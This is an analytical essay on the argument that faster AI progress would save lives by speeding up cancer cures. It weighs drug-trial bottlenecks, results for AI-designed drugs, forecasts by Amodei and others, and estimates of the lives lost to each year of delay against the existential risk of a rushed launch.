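# The "cure for cancer" argument: is faster progress in AI good in itself, and how should delay be weighed against haste?

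## The argument and its premises

The "cure for cancer" argument is a moral case for reaching more capable artificial intelligence (AI) sooner. It holds that people suffer and die of diseases because no one has yet been clever enough to find the cures. A machine that did research better than any human might find them, and the sooner it existed, the fewer people would die waiting. Cancer stands for a longer list of problems that usually includes heart disease, ageing and extreme poverty. Careful proponents make the argument conditional on the machine doing what people intend and on political institutions being able to cope with it. Others leave these conditions out, and much of the dispute is about whether they hold.

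Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People suffer and die from problems that more intelligence would solve.
2. AI can supply that intelligence.
3. Earlier cures save people whom later cures cannot, because those people die in the meantime.
4. So faster progress in AI is good, provided that people have solved the problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend) and of politics before the most powerful systems arrive.

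The urgency comes from the claim about earlier cures. People can still enjoy most benefits that arrive late. A household that got electric light in 1940 instead of 1930 lost ten years of it but had it from then on, whereas a patient who dies in 2039 gets nothing from a cure found in 2040. On this argument, though, speed matters only for what it brings, and reaching an AI that cured nothing sooner would have no value. These steps therefore don't support the stronger claim that progress in AI is good in itself.

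The opening premise groups together two kinds of death. Nobody knows how to cure most cancers once they have spread, whereas measles is preventable and children still die of it for lack of money or a working clinic. More intelligence bears directly on curing cancer. It helps with measles only indirectly, by making prevention cheaper or the country richer, and someone still has to deliver it. Delivery is one of the political problems in the proviso, along with who controls the AI systems and whether their owners use them to take power.

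### The terms of the dispute

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Full alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. A superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its aims, which would make it useful if it were aligned and lethal if it were not. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that no one could ever overturn.

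Launch is the moment when someone deploys a superintelligent system at scale. Real deployment would probably come in stages, but the formal models treat it as a single date, which makes it possible to ask when that date should be. Launch risk is the probability that launching on a given date causes extinction. Delay cost is the lives and well-being lost because a benefit arrives later than it could have. If a treatment that could have come in 2040 comes in 2041, the delay cost is the deaths it would have prevented in between, plus the suffering it would have spared those who lived through the wait.

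How delay weighs against haste also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who will exist whatever is chosen. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist count as well. Extinction is terrible on both views because it kills everyone alive. On the impersonal view, it also prevents every later generation from existing, so the same launch risk weighs far more heavily against the same number of deaths from delay.

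### Two questions that people run together

A defender of the argument may be answering either of two questions. The first is whether speed is good when the proviso holds, that is, whether it is better for the cures to come in 2035 than in 2045 if the systems are aligned and the institutions are sound. The second is what to do when the proviso fails, or when nobody knows whether it holds.

Agreeing that faster AI progress is good in itself settles very little about how to weigh delay against haste. An ambulance should reach the hospital quickly, but that doesn't settle whether the driver should take a bridge that may be down. A person can accept all four steps and still want AI developers to slow down, because they think alignment is unsolved and solving it would take time. Someone else may think the danger is small but still doubt that haste does much good, for example because hospitals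 and regulators couldn't absorb the cures any faster.

In public argument, people often answer one question as if it were the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky has held both of the opposed positions, and his career helps show how the two questions differ.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky is now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, but he began as an accelerationist, someone who wants the technology as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, traced his conversion to a library copy of *True Names* by the novelist Vernor Vinge, where he read that history would reach "a kind of singularity", a point past which extrapolation breaks down. A few months after reading it, he published the essay *Staring Into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to a mailing list dated 18 November, announced the essay and gave its "Interim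 Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of minds smarter than human ones.

Another message two weeks later makes his view of the proviso at the time plain. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) separated the problems humans had to solve before the Singularity from those they could leave until after it. He put whether the Singularity was a good thing, and whether the "Powers" it produced would be ethical, in the second group. He wrote that people needed only provisional answers for now, and his were "almost certainly" and "of course". The job was to make smarter minds as soon as possible and let them handle the rest. So he hadn't entirely overlooked alignment, but he had left it to the superintelligence.

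By 1999 he had a different reason to hurry. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable, because he expected nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) to make possible a war that could kill everyone, and he thought AI had to come first. This is an argument from background risk, the yearly risk that persists until superintelligence is launched, and it can favour haste even if AI never cures a disease. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, criticised himself for how he made this switch. Noticing around 1997 or 1998 that human survival was at stake should have made him rethink everything, but he kept the old plan and found a new justification for it.

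The same essay gives some evidence for Yudkowsky's early suspicion of caution. He cites an estimate that slow approval by the FDA, the American drug regulator, prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful medicines off the market and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by holding back good ones. On those figures, the delay does 4 to 24 times as much harm as it prevents. The estimate is second-hand and its range is very wide. Still, the asymmetry behind it is believable, because the victims of a bad drug are visible, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely make the news. In 2008 he still thought this record was a fair reason to be irritated by people who remark that technology has risks as well as benefits.

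The record doesn't apply to extinction, however, because no one would be left to learn from the mistake and try again. Thalidomide, which came up in the discussion he was answering, caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but regulators could learn from that catastrophe.

Yudkowsky reached this point himself in late 2002, as he recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). By 2001 he had recognised the problem of what he called Friendly AI, roughly today's alignment, but had carried on regardless. Then he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, saw what they would really have done, and knew that he had to stop. He had explicitly listed the risk of a fundamental mistake and built careful arguments for tolerating it, but had never treated it as something that could happen. Afterwards he adopted a stricter rule of not proceeding until he knew positively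 that it was safe.

That rule delays the benefits of AI and may not even improve safety. One commenter on the post thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another replied that arriving first is worth nothing unless the plan leads to a good outcome, and the disagreement has changed little since.

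### The moratorium debate of 2023

The argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when an open letter signed by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month halt to the training of powerful AI systems. One early attack on the letter was *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published by Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past panics over technology. It condemned the letter as "ethically ruinous" on the grounds that a slowdown would kill people whom AI-assisted drug discovery could have saved. It also compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 wrongly predicted mass famine. The piece relies mostly on this comparison, because if the danger is imaginary, the proviso is met automatically and only the deaths from delay remain to be counted. But Ehrlich's error about food is weak evidence about AI, and the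 piece offers little on the danger itself beyond remarking that chess is a poor model of the real world and that returns to intelligence may diminish.

The journalist Kelsey Piper took the same deaths just as seriously but favoured slowing down. She wrote *The Costs of Caution* (2023) after a Twitter user, Josh Cason, had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with a terminal illness who don't have until Christmas. She thought this objection deserved a full hearing. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, and nearly all of those deaths are in some sense preventable with sufficiently advanced medical technology. Five million families a year bury a child under five. The qualifier "in some sense" matters because the daily figure includes everyone who dies of old age. It is therefore an upper limit on the lives any technology could save, well above what an AI launched tomorrow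 would save in its first months.

Piper's account of how AI would help is mostly about the number of researchers. The computing power used to train an AI system can afterwards run many copies of it. She cites an estimate that the hardware needed to train a GPT-6, then two generations ahead of OpenAI's newest model, could perform tens of millions of tasks in parallel, and she expects even more copies by the time AI is superhuman. Instead of tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, there could be hundreds of millions, each better than the best person at every part of the job, from having the idea to getting it through the bureaucracy. She puts this at more than a thousand times the present effort, which is the low end of the range her figures imply, since 100 million is a thousand times 100,000.

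Piper then reasons that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such systems. The year 2200 was 177 years away in 2023, and if research sped up in strict proportion to effort, a thousandfold increase would do that much work in about nine weeks. Piper speaks of years, so her estimate allows for a lot of wasted effort. Whether it allows for enough depends on how much of medical research is thinking and how much is waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made forecasts about cancer that depend on the same thing.

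Piper suspects that even this picture is too modest, because it assumes a world like today's except that talent is no longer scarce. People who expected electricity only to replace torches would not have foreseen the washing machine or the smartphone. She thinks that, if things go well, AI of this kind would more or less bring the 24th century into the 21st.

Piper still wants to go slower. Her grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. But the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed to her too high, assuming that people had not made much progress on building such systems safely. She was optimistic that they would if they had much more time. Piper therefore accepts that speed is good under the proviso but denies that the proviso holds yet, and she admits that waiting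 will reduce the chance of a longer life for people like her grandparents. Few other contributions to the dispute separate the question of whether speed is good under the proviso from the question of whether the proviso holds so clearly.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October of that year, makes the argument without a proviso. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes AI as a universal problem solver. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI would have prevented them but people stopped it from existing.

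The claim that slowing AI costs lives is causal, and Piper agrees with it as far as the benefits go. Calling this "murder" is a separate, moral charge that is much harder to sustain. Murder is intentional killing, and a person who supports a pause to prevent a catastrophe neither kills the cancer patient nor intends the death. Proponents of the argument don't need the charge, since it is enough that the deaths are bad and avoidable. Andreessen also counts only the lives AI could save. In reply, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The point about lives lost is fair, but the question about medicine is less damaging than it sounds because, on Piper's account, the systems that would transform medicine are the same general-purpose ones that people want to slow.

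In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures far sooner and that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built it. Delay would lead to more deaths, they write, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. Their claim that delay loses no lives depends on disaster being nearly certain. If the risk of disaster at launch were one in ten, an early launch would have a nine in ten chance of saving the patients who would otherwise die during the wait. Those deaths would have to be weighed against the one in ten chance of killing everybody.

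People were still discussing the argument in 2026. On 1 January, a16z reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, though this suggests only that the firm stands by it. A more substantial contribution was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to do what is best for people already alive.

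## How far more intelligence would speed up a cancer cure

Parts of cancer research consist of waiting, and even the thousandfold research effort that Piper imagined would not by itself shorten them. The path of a single drug from the laboratory to the clinic shows where those waits occur and which of them AI could reduce.

### From target to patient

The work starts with a target, usually a protein that a tumour needs to grow. Finding one takes both thought and experiment. Published data may already point to the right protein, but someone still has to block it in living cells and see whether the cells stop dividing. Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the target without poisoning the patient. That step suits AI well because it is mostly a search through possible compounds. Getting from a target to a candidate molecule usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0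 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review of the field.

Animal tests come next. They take months because the animals need time to respond, and they are a poor guide to how people will respond. Emilia Javorsky (2026) writes in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that 97% of mouse cures fail in humans. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

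Researchers test the remaining drugs in people in three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in a small group, phase 2 tests whether the drug has any effect on the disease, and phase 3 compares it with the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The 2026 review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the three phases take 10.8 years on average for cancer drugs, and that a drug has less than a 5% chance of getting through them all. Very little of that time is spent thinking, because doctors have to find willing patients with the right kind of tumour, and a trial that measures survival has to run until enough patients have died to show a difference.

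A regulator then spends up to a year reviewing the results. This is mostly reading, and AI could speed it up. After approval, a company has to manufacture the drug at scale, and an insurer or health ministry has to agree to pay for it, which can take years and in poor countries may never happen.

More drugs fail in phase 2 than at any other stage. Across all diseases between 2003 and 2011, about 64% of drugs passed phase 1, 32% of those passed phase 2, and 60% of those passed phase 3. Regulators then approved 83% of the remaining drugs, so roughly one in ten drugs that entered trials was approved. A phase 2 failure often means that the drug acted as designed but patients did not improve because the target was wrong.

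### What faster discovery would buy

Suppose a cancer drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with five spent finding the target, developing the molecule and testing it in animals, and seven spent on trials and approval. If AI cut the first five years to almost nothing, the drug would still take about seven, making the process 1.7 times as fast. A more intelligent AI couldn't improve on that unless it also changed the trials. With 10.8 years of trials, the average for cancer, the speedup would be smaller, because saving the same five years would only cut the total from about 16 years to 11.

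Failed trials make the wait longer. Suppose 20 drugs for one kind of cancer enter trials together, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If none does, the researchers start again with 20 more. The average wait is the length of a round divided by the chance that a round succeeds. If a round takes seven years, the average wait is 7 ÷ 0.64, or about 11 years. In the table, each row keeps the improvements of the row above and adds another.

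| What AI changes | Years per round | Chance that at least one of 20 drugs works | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 64% | 18.7 years |
| Discovery takes no time | 7 | 64% | 10.9 years |
| Each drug's chance doubles to 10% | 7 | 88% | 8.0 years |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 3.5 | 88% | 4.0 years |
| Trials and approval take one year | 1 | 88% | 1.1 years |

Instant discovery saves nearly eight years here because it shortens every round. Once discovery is instant, further gains have to come from better drugs or quicker trials. AI could also supply 60 drugs instead of 20, which would raise the chance of a success from 64% to 95% even if the drugs were no better, but someone would have to pay for three times as many trials and find patients for them.

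These figures assume that the drugs fail independently. If all 20 attack the same target, they will all fail if that target is wrong, so the chance of at least one success is closer to 5% than to 64%. Companies also don't wait for one batch to fail before starting the next, so actual waits would be shorter than those in the table.

Whether trials can get shorter depends partly on how well the drugs work. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A two-group trial of a weak drug (d = 0.2) therefore needs 400 patients per group, or 800 in total, while a trial of a strong one (d = 1) needs 16 per group, or 32 in total, which could save years of recruiting.

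More intelligence doesn't make the disease progress any faster, though. Most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer die within a year, so a cure would be obvious in about that time. But early breast cancer can return a decade or more after surgery. Showing that a drug prevents this takes at least as long, unless doctors have an earlier sign, in the blood or on a scan, that reliably predicts who will relapse.

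### How AI-designed drugs have done

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This step usually takes three to five years, so the saving was between one and a half and three and a half years. The 18-month figure comes from the company, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about it for that reason.

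*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 adults in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test its safety. The amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres large enough to matter. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. The investigators asked for longer trials in more varied patients, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet.

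Rentosertib first entered human trials in 2022, and the first phase 3 patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor that tracks the field. The drug therefore took roughly four years to get from its first human trial to the start of its final one, which is longer than all the time saved in discovery.

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, reviewed the pipelines of companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, about half of them in oncology. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. Of 24 compounds with phase 1 results, 21 succeeded (87.5%), against a historical range of 40 to 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal for the industry.

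With only ten drugs, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI might have improved phase 2 greatly or made it worse. The phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance, since the same calculation gives 68% to 97%, but the choice of targets may partly explain it. Bender and colleagues, whom the cancer review cites, note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are already less likely.

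*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, suggests a plausible reason for the difference between the two phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps the patient, and AI has shown no clear advantage there yet. Of the improvements listed in the table, AI has begun to deliver faster discovery but has not shown that it can double each drug's chance of success.

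*Must AI cure cancer?*, from Faster, Please!, summarises a more hopeful report by Goldman Sachs. The bank looked at about 100 AI-developed drug candidates and put their overall success rate at 10%, against 6% historically, with gains in phase 2 as well as phase 1. The estimate must rely on assumptions about the later stages, because by October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. It also includes old drugs that AI has matched to new diseases. Despite the higher success rate, the bank expects AI to cut only about three years from the time it takes to bring a drug to market, half of them in discovery. That would shorten the 12 years in the example to nine.

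*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that predicts which drugs will win approval. Given one drug that was approved and one that wasn't, it picks the right one about four times in five. But its best predictors include the results of earlier trials and the sponsor's record. Because it relies on trial results, the model can help a company decide which trials to continue, but it can't replace trials.

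AI drug discovery has produced few good results in cancer so far. Exscientia tested an AI-designed drug, EXS21546, in patients with kidney and lung cancer, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. It stopped the programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of failures. Schrödinger halted another cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. There was a modest advance on 29 July 2026, when the FDA gave Fast Track status to ISM6331, Insilico's drug for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, according to IntuitionLabs's *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. Fast Track status means closer contact with the regulator and possibly a quicker review, but it is not evidence that the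 drug works.

### Amodei's compressed century

All of these drugs came from specialised tools, but Dario Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about far more capable AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of AI systems that do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, directing laboratory robots or human technicians, and inventing new methods. We could therefore infer little about these systems from a poor record among specialised tools at analysing other people's data.

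He doesn't expect them to transform medicine overnight. He thinks intelligence is one of several inputs, and that adding more of it helps little when the others run short, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. In biology the other inputs are good data and time for experiments, and the body's complexity makes both harder to get.

Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many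 of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei guesses that AI could make progress ten times faster than usual, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time to run.

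Researchers published the CRISPR gene-editing method in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment that used it in late 2023. Greater intelligence might have removed most of the 25 years before the idea, but the argument leaves out the 11 years after it, much of which went on laboratory work and trials. If discoveries came ten times as fast and trials didn't change, a great many promising treatments would be waiting for trials.

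The forecast depends on faster trials, and Amodei expects them. He argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge study can detect so small a benefit. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a very good drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts in a decade.

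Amodei is right about the size of trials, because larger effects can be detected with fewer patients, as the 16/d² rule shows. The COVID vaccines are a weaker precedent for the length of trials because, as Javorsky points out, COVID runs its course in about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases take decades. Amodei replies that AI may produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that less depends on human trials. Javorsky calls reliable early markers of disease the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine, and thinks they could shrink decade-long trials to a few years. Finding those markers is partly an intellectual problem, so she and Amodei disagree less here than their conclusions suggest.

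### Experiments, data and incentives

The objection that research takes calendar time predates the current AI boom. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly (2008) used the title word for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no machine could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have written and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet and the experiments that would produce them run at the speed of living cells. Simulations don't remove this limit, since someone has to check them against the real process at its own pace.

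Kelly was arguing against an instant Singularity, in which an AI cures everything within days of its arrival. He accepted that AI would accelerate science. His argument therefore counts against cures in a week, as Amodei concedes, but it is much weaker against cures in a decade.

Protein folding is a useful test of Kelly's view. He mocked a scenario in which an AI solves the problem in a few hours. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, can now predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, so calculation has replaced much laboratory work. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, as Kelly would have expected. No comparable data exist on how tumours respond to drugs in people. Trey Ideker, who leads a publicly funded programme in precision cancer treatment, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight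 years, though he didn't think AI alone would solve it.

Javorsky goes further and argues that the main bottlenecks are poor data, old rules and bad incentives rather than intelligence. The FDA's framework for judging whether drugs work dates from 1962 and relies on the average result across a whole population, so a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail its trial and never reach them. She also argues that cancer mortality has barely moved even though medical knowledge has grown very fast, doubling every 73 days by 2020 on some estimates.

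That last piece of evidence is weak. The American cancer death rate fell by 33% between 1991 and 2021, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Executive Summary* (2024). Seven in ten American patients now survive for at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s, as Scientific American reported in *70 Percent of Cancer Patients Now Survive at Least Five Years*. Some cancers have changed little, including oesophageal cancer, which killed Javorsky's father and whose five-year survival rate went from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years. But the number of papers is a poor measure of how much intelligence anyone has applied to a problem, especially if up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, as Javorsky herself says.

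Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, agrees with much of her essay. In *F Cancer* (2026), he accepts that incentives stop useful drugs and that biology is harder than Silicon Valley supposes, but he thinks she plays down the need for better algorithms. He quotes Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that today's models learned human language and not the language of chemistry and biology. Marcus thinks a lack of intelligence is also holding back cures, but that current language models are the wrong kind of AI to fix it.

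Piper was more restrained at a live debate in 2026 than she had been in 2023. According to Slow Boring, a newsletter that carried the discussion, she expects people to keep curing cancer at roughly the rate of the last 40 years, because language models do well at tasks whose results are easy to verify and many tasks in cancer biology aren't like that. A program usually passes or fails its tests within seconds, but researchers may not know whether blocking a protein helps a patient until the end of a phase 2 trial. She was talking about language models, not every possible AI, so this needn't contradict her earlier view.

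Her baseline, a fall of 33% in 30 years, is respectable but slow, at about 1.3% a year. At that pace the American cancer death rate would fall only about 12% in another decade and would take half a century to halve. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which drug companies can't repeat.

### "Relics of the past"

Amodei made a bolder claim in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. In a video for investors, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). He added that an "age of miracles" was possible "if we do this right". Three months earlier, he had written that the promise to cure cancer was more of a cliché than an inspiration and that most people found it deceptive (Kalinic, *Anthropic's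 Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*).

The new claim is more demanding than the 2024 essay because its timeline has apparently already begun, whereas the essay's began only when powerful AI arrived, whenever that might be. At the usual pace of trials, most cancer drugs that reach patients by 2036 would already have to be in human testing. A disease becomes a relic only when nearly everyone who has it can get the cure. Cancer is also more than 200 distinct diseases, as Catherine Young, a senior fellow at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, put it in reply to an earlier forecast. The claim therefore requires something like the bottom row of the table for a great many cancers at once.

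Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and Germany's former health minister, answered that AI could help treat these diseases but that curing all of them in ten years was impossible. He said it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public, according to Guzmán, in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, compared the video to the promises of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company.

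Ricks thought such a timeline would be amazing but wasn't likely, and he named proof from randomised human trials as the slowest part. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS". He said his company had tested about 50 AI firms on some 10,000 compounds and that none of the firms had produced a working drug on its own.

Leiden's exercise measured the AI tools of its day, while Amodei is forecasting what much better ones will do. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who had objected to similar forecasts earlier in the year, saying that there was no precedent for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. That is true, but Amodei's argument is that this kind of AI has no precedent either. Ricks's objection is harder to answer because it concerns a step that AI has so far done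 little to shorten. Still, "impossible" may be too strong a word for a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and "very unlikely" fits the evidence better. A large reduction in deaths from some cancers is much more plausible than the end of all cancers.

Huffington objects that how people live causes an estimated 80% of chronic disease and premature death. But this doesn't limit what medicine can do, since doctors already use drugs to treat high blood pressure and obesity in people who haven't changed their habits.

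### Cures that go unused

Once a cure is found, it still has to reach patients. Britain began vaccinating teenage girls in 2008 against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Within 15 years the disease had fallen by 90% among women in their twenties, according to figures from The Economist relayed in Slashdot's *Cancer Death Rates Fall One-Third in US Since 1990s*. The vaccine already works, but many girls in poorer countries still don't get it for lack of money, clinics and people to give the injections. Amodei says medicines have an unusually good record of reaching people once they exist, which is fair for rich countries but much less so for the rest of the world.

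Sometimes the obstacle is price, which more research can help lower. CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers immune cells to attack a cancer, costs about $500,000 per patient. Javorsky thinks using donor cells instead of the patient's own could lower this to between $10,000 and $20,000. If an AI worked out how to do that, more patients could get a treatment that already exists.

In other cases nobody can make enough money from the drug. Tanespimycin, an experimental cancer drug, was difficult to produce and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was hard to justify. Javorsky's other example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020 and that patients still can't get. She blames the market, because doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly to slow resistance, which keeps sales low. But the 2020 experiments were on bacteria and mice, so halicin is a promising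 drug that still needs human trials. If AI found many more drugs like it, someone would have to pay for human trials of each one.

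## What a year's delay costs in lives

Delaying AI by a year costs lives only if it makes a working cure reach patients later. The expected number of extra deaths is a product of four numbers:

delay cost = deaths per year × share the cure would prevent × probability that AI brings the cure × years by which the cure comes later

The deaths are the best known of the four. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho et al., 2026) estimates that cancer killed 9.76 million people in 2024. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) puts the toll at more than 26,000 a day. All causes together kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year, somewhat more than the 150,000 a day in Piper's essay.

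The share of cancer deaths that a cure would prevent depends on how many cancers it works for and how many patients get it. Lung cancer causes 19% of cancer deaths, so a cure for lung cancer alone would prevent about a fifth. Even a cure for every cancer would not prevent every cancer death. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of cancer deaths are already avoidable, 33% through prevention and 15% through earlier detection and better access to treatment. A new cure might fail to reach many of the patients in that 15% for the same reasons that existing treatment does.

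The probability accounts for doubt about whether AI can find the cure and whether ordinary research would have found it just as soon. If ordinary research would have, the delay causes no extra deaths.

A year's delay to AI might also set the cure back by less than a year, because laboratories would go on collecting data and hospitals could prepare for more trials, which might help the AI reach a cure faster. But long trials and a slow rollout don't by themselves reduce the deaths from delay. Suppose AI arrives in 2035 and the cure follows in 2042. If launching the AI a year later pushes the cure back to 2043, the people it would have saved in 2042 die. If a cure instead reaches another tenth of patients each year for ten years, starting a year late means that a tenth of patients miss it in each of those years, which adds up to one full year's deaths.

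The table applies the formula to a one-year delay in AI. Only the death figures are estimated from data. The other inputs illustrate what a cautious person and an optimist about AI medicine might believe.

| Case | Deaths per year | Share prevented | Chance that AI brings the cure | Years the cure comes later | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, cautious | 9.76 million | 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 290,000 |
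| Cancer, optimistic | 9.76 million | 80% | 90% | 1 | 7.0 million |
| All causes, cautious | 62 million | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 620,000 |
| All causes, optimistic | 62 million | 80% | 80% | 1 | 40 million |

For all causes of death, the cautious estimate is 1,700 deaths per day of delay and the optimistic one is 109,000, which is 64 times higher. Attributing the whole daily death toll to delay means setting the other three numbers to one, which assumes that AI will certainly end death from every cause and that nothing else could.

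The number of deaths will also change before any cure arrives. UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026) gives a projection of 17.5 million cancer deaths a year by 2050 if rates at each age stay as they are, because the world's population is growing and ageing. On that projection, delaying a cure from 2050 to 2051 would lead to nearly 80% more deaths than the table suggests.

### Competing causes of death

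A patient cured of cancer at 75 will still die eventually, quite possibly of heart disease at 88. So the number of deaths prevented is a poor measure of how much life a cure would add.

Demographers use a cause-elimination life table to estimate how much longer people would live if one cause of death disappeared. They take the death rates at each age, remove the deaths from that cause, and calculate life expectancy from the rates that remain. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, found that abolishing cancer in Germany would add 3.25 years to life expectancy at birth. Taipei Times (2024) reported an official figure of 3.46 years for Taiwan. For the United States, *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) gives just over three years for cancer and almost four for heart disease.

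These gains are small for a disease that causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries because an adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Abolishing a cause that accounts for a quarter of deaths at every age would cut that risk by a quarter, which is like being 3.3 years younger. In general, the gain is about 8 × log₂(1/(1 − share)) years. Cancer caused 25.84% of deaths in Taiwan, so the formula gives 3.45 years. The match is this close partly by luck, since cancer's share of deaths varies with age. By the same rule, even halving every adult's risk of death would add only about eight years.

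The three years are also an average over everybody, including the large majority who would not have died of cancer. An American born around 2000 had a 22% chance of dying of it, so an average gain of three years means about 14 years for each person the cure would save. If the same held worldwide, the seven million deaths in the optimistic cancer case would amount to nearly 100 million lost years of life. If the cure would save every cancer patient, a year's delay would lose about 137 million years of life, or six days for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

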